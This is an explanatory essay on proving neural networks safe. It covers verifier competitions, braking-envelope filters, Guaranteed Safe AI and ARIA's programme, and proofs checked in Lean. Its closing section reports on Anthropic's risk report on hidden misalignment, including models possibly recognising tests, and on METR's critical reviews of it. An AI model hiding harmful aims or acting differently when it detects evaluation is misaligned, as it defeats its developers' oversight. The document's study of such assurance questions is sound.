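Verifiers work with ranges of inputs instead of single inputs. For example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), whose sum is the output. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron can reach 1, so adding their ranges gives an upper limit of 2, which is too high. The verifier then splits the problem at x = 0. On each side, one neuron stays at 0 and the limit falls to 1, which proves the property for every x in the range.

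The difficulty is the number of splits. In the worst case, each neuron doubles the number of cases, so the number of cases for 300 neurons has 91 digits. Good verifiers avoid most of the splits by calculating tighter ranges.

Aviation engineers already use such proofs for small networks. In the report by Castrillón-Mazo and colleagues, Arthur Clavière of Collins Aerospace describes a process for networks with hundreds or thousands of weights and fewer than 10 inputs. These networks typically replace a large table or a slow calculation, such as one that recommends an economical cruising altitude. The verifier compares the network with the table or calculation it replaces over the entire input space, so the result also covers inputs absent from the training and test data.

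Clavière and Claire Pagetti of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA also reported success with networks that replace the tables of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. They also explored a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing, but verified only that it withstands some foreseeable disturbances. The images are much larger than the inputs to ACAS Xu. The ACAS Xu tables also specify the right answer for every input, but nobody has a table of everything a runway can look like, so the runway network lacks a specification.

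The 2026 competition covered a wider range of networks. Ladner and colleagues report the results below for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | Stability in part of a simplified flight model | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Filters for questions to chatbots | 4,000 | Correct class throughout a region around variants of a sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
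| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Suitable advice in defined kinds of encounter | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after tiny changes to a picture | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after small changes to a picture | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to one, several or all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

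Lee's statement about size is wrong for the image classifier with 138 million parameters. But each of those 18 proofs covers only a single picture and small changes to it, and does not show whether the network will recognize the next picture. The ACAS Xu proofs cover a much smaller network but are more informative. One of the standard properties is that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

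Of the networks in the table, the vision transformers are the most similar to today's language models, and their designers made them unusually shallow and narrow so that verifiers could process them. A small language model with 1.4 billion parameters is about 18,000 times larger. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer properties. But it gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition, and the designers of the transformer test warn that the test may not expose false proofs. The proofs for chatbot filters don't cover language models either, only a small network that sorts a language model's output. Lee's practical claim still holds for language models.

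For the traffic-sign networks, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, and the winning tool found counterexamples to 36 of them. In those 36 cases, small changes to the picture make the network misread the sign. A better verifier would not fix these errors, so the networks themselves have to improve.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One network in the competition was trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value. It labels 83.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and for 66.0% of the test pictures there is a proof that no change within that limit would alter the correct label. For a network of the same design trained for changes four times as large, the corresponding figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. This is the most direct evidence here for the trade-off Lee describes, although it concerns only one kind of guarantee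 and current training methods.

Verifiers also make mistakes. In the competition's main track, NeuralSAT had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner had one. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but real processors round, so the result in a borderline case can be different on the machine. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for tools to produce proofs that others can check.

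None of this would have helped much with the Cruise accident. To prove that a robotaxi will never drive off with someone underneath it, engineers would need to specify which combinations of camera, radar and wheel-sensor readings mean that a person is there. Nobody knows how to write that specification. Until someone does, even a verifier that could handle a network of any size would have nothing to check the network against.

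## What can still be guaranteed, and what this means for AI safety programmes

At the Dutch colloquium in 2025, Lee asked how engineers can get the advantages of intelligence with acceptable risk. He had already given three answers in the slides for his 2024 Topos talk. Engineers can treat the AI as a noisy sensor, limit the actions it can take, or rely on formal methods, which provide confidence only "in a model, not in a system".

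Engineers have long built reliable machines from sensors that are sometimes wrong. Suppose a camera network misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and a radar also misses one in 1,000. If the misses are unrelated, both systems miss only one pedestrian in a million. But if one in ten of the camera's misses happens in conditions that also make the radar fail, both miss about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse. A person falling into the lane from the side might well confuse both systems.

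### A brake that the network cannot override

Lee's second answer is envelope protection, a simple, checkable mechanism that blocks any command that would take a system outside set limits. He compares it to the flight computers that limit what a human pilot can do.

A car traveling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) needs 35 m to stop if it covers 10 m in the half second before its brakes take hold and another 25 m as they slow it at 8 m/s². Engineers can put a filter between the neural network and the controls. The filter passes on the network's commands as long as the nearest obstacle is more than 35 m away, with a little extra for the time between checks. Otherwise, it brakes, and the car stops short of any stationary obstacle, whatever the network commands. If the network could still accelerate the car at 3 m/s² during the half-second delay, the stopping distance would rise to 39 m, so the filter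 has to cut off the accelerator at once or allow for the extra distance.

On ice, where the car slows at only 2 m/s², it needs 110 m to stop. A filter still set for 8 m/s² will start braking 35 m from the obstacle, and the car will hit it at about 17 m/s, not much slower than before it braked. Engineers could assume ice everywhere, which would make the guarantee hold all year. But the car would then have to stay 110 m from everything ahead, or slow to about 11 m/s to stop within 35 m.

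This is a problem for Lee's strong claim. The proof about the car holds under its stated assumptions however large the network is, and even if the network learns while driving. Lee could reply that the certainty is about the filter and the intelligence is in the network, so no single component has both. That's true, and it limits what engineers can guarantee to what a simple rule can express. The filter also has to know where the obstacles are, which on a public road usually requires another neural network. Still, a filter could easily have enforced a rule that the Cruise taxi lacked, which is to stay put after a collision.

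A working group at the 2025 seminar Lee co-organized at Schloss Dagstuhl, Germany, gave similar advice. Its members included engineers from Airbus and Collins Aerospace, and they discussed aircraft, cars, trains and medical devices. Castrillón-Mazo and colleagues report that the group thought AI was easiest to defend when it supplements human judgment or expensive hardware, with monitors and backup controllers to contain its errors. The group also wanted developers to state the remaining probability of failure openly. It noted that aviation regulators currently certify only machine-learning components trained offline, so a network that learns in flight would not qualify. Developers must also make sure that retraining a network doesn't void its existing certification.

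Envelopes are harder to build than the braking example suggests. At the same seminar, Jonathan Sprinkle of Vanderbilt University explained that the theory behind them relies on quantities such as acceleration, which are hard to get from a vehicle's sensors. Filtering the noise out of the readings takes time, so the car needs a longer gap. At 20 m/s, each additional tenth of a second adds 2 m to that gap.

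### Guarantees relative to a world model

Guaranteed Safe AI is a more ambitious version of the same idea. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed it as a family of approaches for advanced AI, and the 17 authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Each approach has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
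- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a guarantee, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

In the braking example, the world model is the stopping-distance formula and the assumption about grip. The specification is that the car never touches a stationary obstacle, and the verifier only has to check some algebra.

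The guarantee doesn't have to be absolute. It can be a proof that the AI always meets the specification, a proven upper limit on the probability that it will not, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes reliable as the computer does more work. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the world model to include uncertainty about itself, and they give a simple formula for what this does to a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

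(1 − ε)ⁿ

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees only about a 96.5% chance of a safe hour. The true chance may be much higher, since a model can be wrong without anyone getting hurt. But to guarantee less than a one-in-a-million chance of harm per hour this way, engineers would need an ε of about three in 100 billion.

Lee's Bayes argument does not apply to this weaker aim. Nobody assigns a probability of 1, so observations can still change the estimate, and the proposal includes monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong. His argument about the origins of logic doesn't apply either, because the verifier has to prove something about the effects of the AI's actions, not about intelligence. His view of scientific models does raise a real difficulty, because the value of ε depends on how well the model fits the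 street, which no proof can establish. I know of no way to justify a figure like three in 100 billion for a public road.

Dalrymple and colleagues expected the objection that the world is too complex to model. One of their replies is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. That inference seems hasty. For a plan to succeed, the AI's model has to be right only about that plan, but a safety guarantee needs a model that is right about everything the AI might do. Their better reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

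### Two critics and a reply

Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds have both criticized these proposals on grounds similar to Lee's. Dickson's example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers could guarantee that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but not that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the software. He expects guarantees about AI in the physical world to be limited in the same way. He also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

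Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users, and supports formal verification as one method among several. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that even a network with a few billion weights is far too large to verify. Developers could prove things about a world model instead, but he says they would still have to convince everyone that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

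*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers both, mainly by arguing that a world model can be imprecise and still be true. If the model specifies only that the car can brake at somewhere between 2 and 8 m/s², a proof that covers the whole range holds on both dry roads and ice. Engineers call this a sound overapproximation. It can even cover events nobody has thought of, as long as they fall within the range. The drawback is that the car has to be more cautious, as with the 110 m gap. If the model of a street allowed a person to appear in front of the car at any moment, the car could be proved safe only if it stayed parked.

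The disagreement is clearest over DNA synthesis machines. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed requiring these machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The reply suggests a narrower test, which rejects a virus's sequence if any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This makes the problem much more manageable, but it would also block some useful gene therapies. A sequence that passes could still be dangerous without infecting anyone, for example if it codes for a toxin.

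The reply also concedes that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, and it does not promise "100% safety". Power grids and supply chains are more promising. The reply also mentions autonomous vehicles among the current or near-future applications, although what happens on a busy street depends heavily on what individuals do.

### ARIA changes course

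Safeguarded AI, a programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run since mid-2024, is the largest test of these ideas described here. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

In November 2025, David Dalrymple, the programme's director and lead author of the 2024 paper, announced a change of course. ARIA had planned to pay a team to develop specialized AI for the programme but cancelled the selection shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models could soon do much of the work anyway. The programme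 would build better tools for them to use, and his first idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

The second programme thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, followed in May 2026. It moves the £18 million intended for specialized AI to the tools. It also says timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. seL4, the verified core of an operating system, is a precedent. It withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

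The new priorities fit Lee's distinction between engineering models, which a firewall can have, and scientific models, which a power grid or a street needs. But ARIA changed course for reasons other than Lee's argument. It cited the speed of AI progress, the poor prospects for international agreement and the faster feedback that software provides. It still plans to move on to physical systems as the tools improve.

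### Proofs from a source nobody trusts

ARIA's plan depends on AI systems producing proofs that people can rely on without trusting the systems. This is possible because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Such proofs are the best counterexample to Lee's "pick one".

In November 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. On a cube, you can get from any corner to any other along at most three edges. The conjecture was that the maximum number of edges needed never grows faster than some fixed polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls running a public collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove it.

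The disproof has a version for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. The part of Lean that does the final checking is small and works the same way whether a mathematician, a neural network or a random number generator wrote the proof. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts accepts the result because of the Lean certificate, without having looked at the proof. The check matters because OpenAI's collection also contains results without a Lean version, and Fortnow (2026) reports in *OpenAI Math Collection* that OpenAI warned some of those "could have issues".

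Lee could correctly point out that the certainty is about shapes, not about the AI, and that we still don't know what the AI will do next. A safety programme can work despite this by letting an AI act only when a checker has approved a proof that the action is acceptable. Engineers would then have a guarantee about the actions, relative to a world model, without having to understand the AI.

For physical systems, the proof is often a certificate, such as the energy-like quantity V in the earlier drone example. A certificate can also allow for wind. Suppose the controller reduces the error in the drone's height to 80% of its previous value at each step, and the wind adds at most 0.1 m per step. If the error starts below 1 m, it can be at most 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.9 m after the next step, which proves that it will never exceed 1 m in any flight that meets these assumptions.

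Real systems are usually too complicated for engineers to write such certificates by hand, so Henzinger advocates training neural networks to provide them. Abate (2025) explains the process in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*. The computer trains a network on a sample of the system's states, then a solver uses the full model to test whether the certificate's conditions hold everywhere. If the solver finds a state where they don't, that state can be added to the training sample. Engineers need to trust only the solver and the model, not the training. Verifiers can still handle only networks of limited size.

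Someone also has to decide what to prove. If gusts can add 0.3 m, the worst case for the drone is 1.1 m and the certificate fails, but a solver can't determine how strong the wind will be. Ammann accepts this and writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people therefore need to examine most carefully.

Even the Hirsch result has this limitation. It rules out a fast version of the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimization problems, if one pictures the method as moving along edges from corner to corner. But Huiberts calls that picture a gross oversimplification. Real programs use tricks such as slightly changing the numbers in a problem, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that a version with such changes runs in polynomial time. The disproof, though correct, therefore doesn't show how real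 software performs.

### Assurance without proof

Most things we rely on have not been proven safe. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a great improvement, but not certainty in Lee's sense.

For cars, the obvious alternative to proof is to count accidents. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a car drives a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. "Probably" is weak here, because a car with exactly that rate would still have a 37% chance of driving that far without one. Reaching 95% confidence would take about three million failure-free miles. Deaths are much rarer, at roughly one per 100 million miles on American roads, so showing with the same confidence that a robotaxi does better would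 take about 300 million miles without a death.

An advantage of counting over proof is that nobody has to define the bad behavior in advance. A record of injuries would include a woman dragged under a car, even if no engineer had imagined such an accident. But the record shows the danger only after someone has been hurt, and it may become unreliable when the software or the surroundings change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of people driving more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

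For the most advanced language models, developers also rely on expert judgment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behavior generally. Hidden misalignment means harmful aims or tendencies that staff have not detected. The report gives four arguments, each of which alone supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion, but, as with the camera and the radar, only if they don't all fail for the same reason. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists as a limitation, is that the models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

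METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto or redact their review, although it made no redactions.

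Assurance that depends on a model's limited abilities gets weaker as models improve. The braking filter, by contrast, works just as well with a more capable network, provided the network can't interfere with the filter or its sensors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after much fuller access to Anthropic's data, again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.
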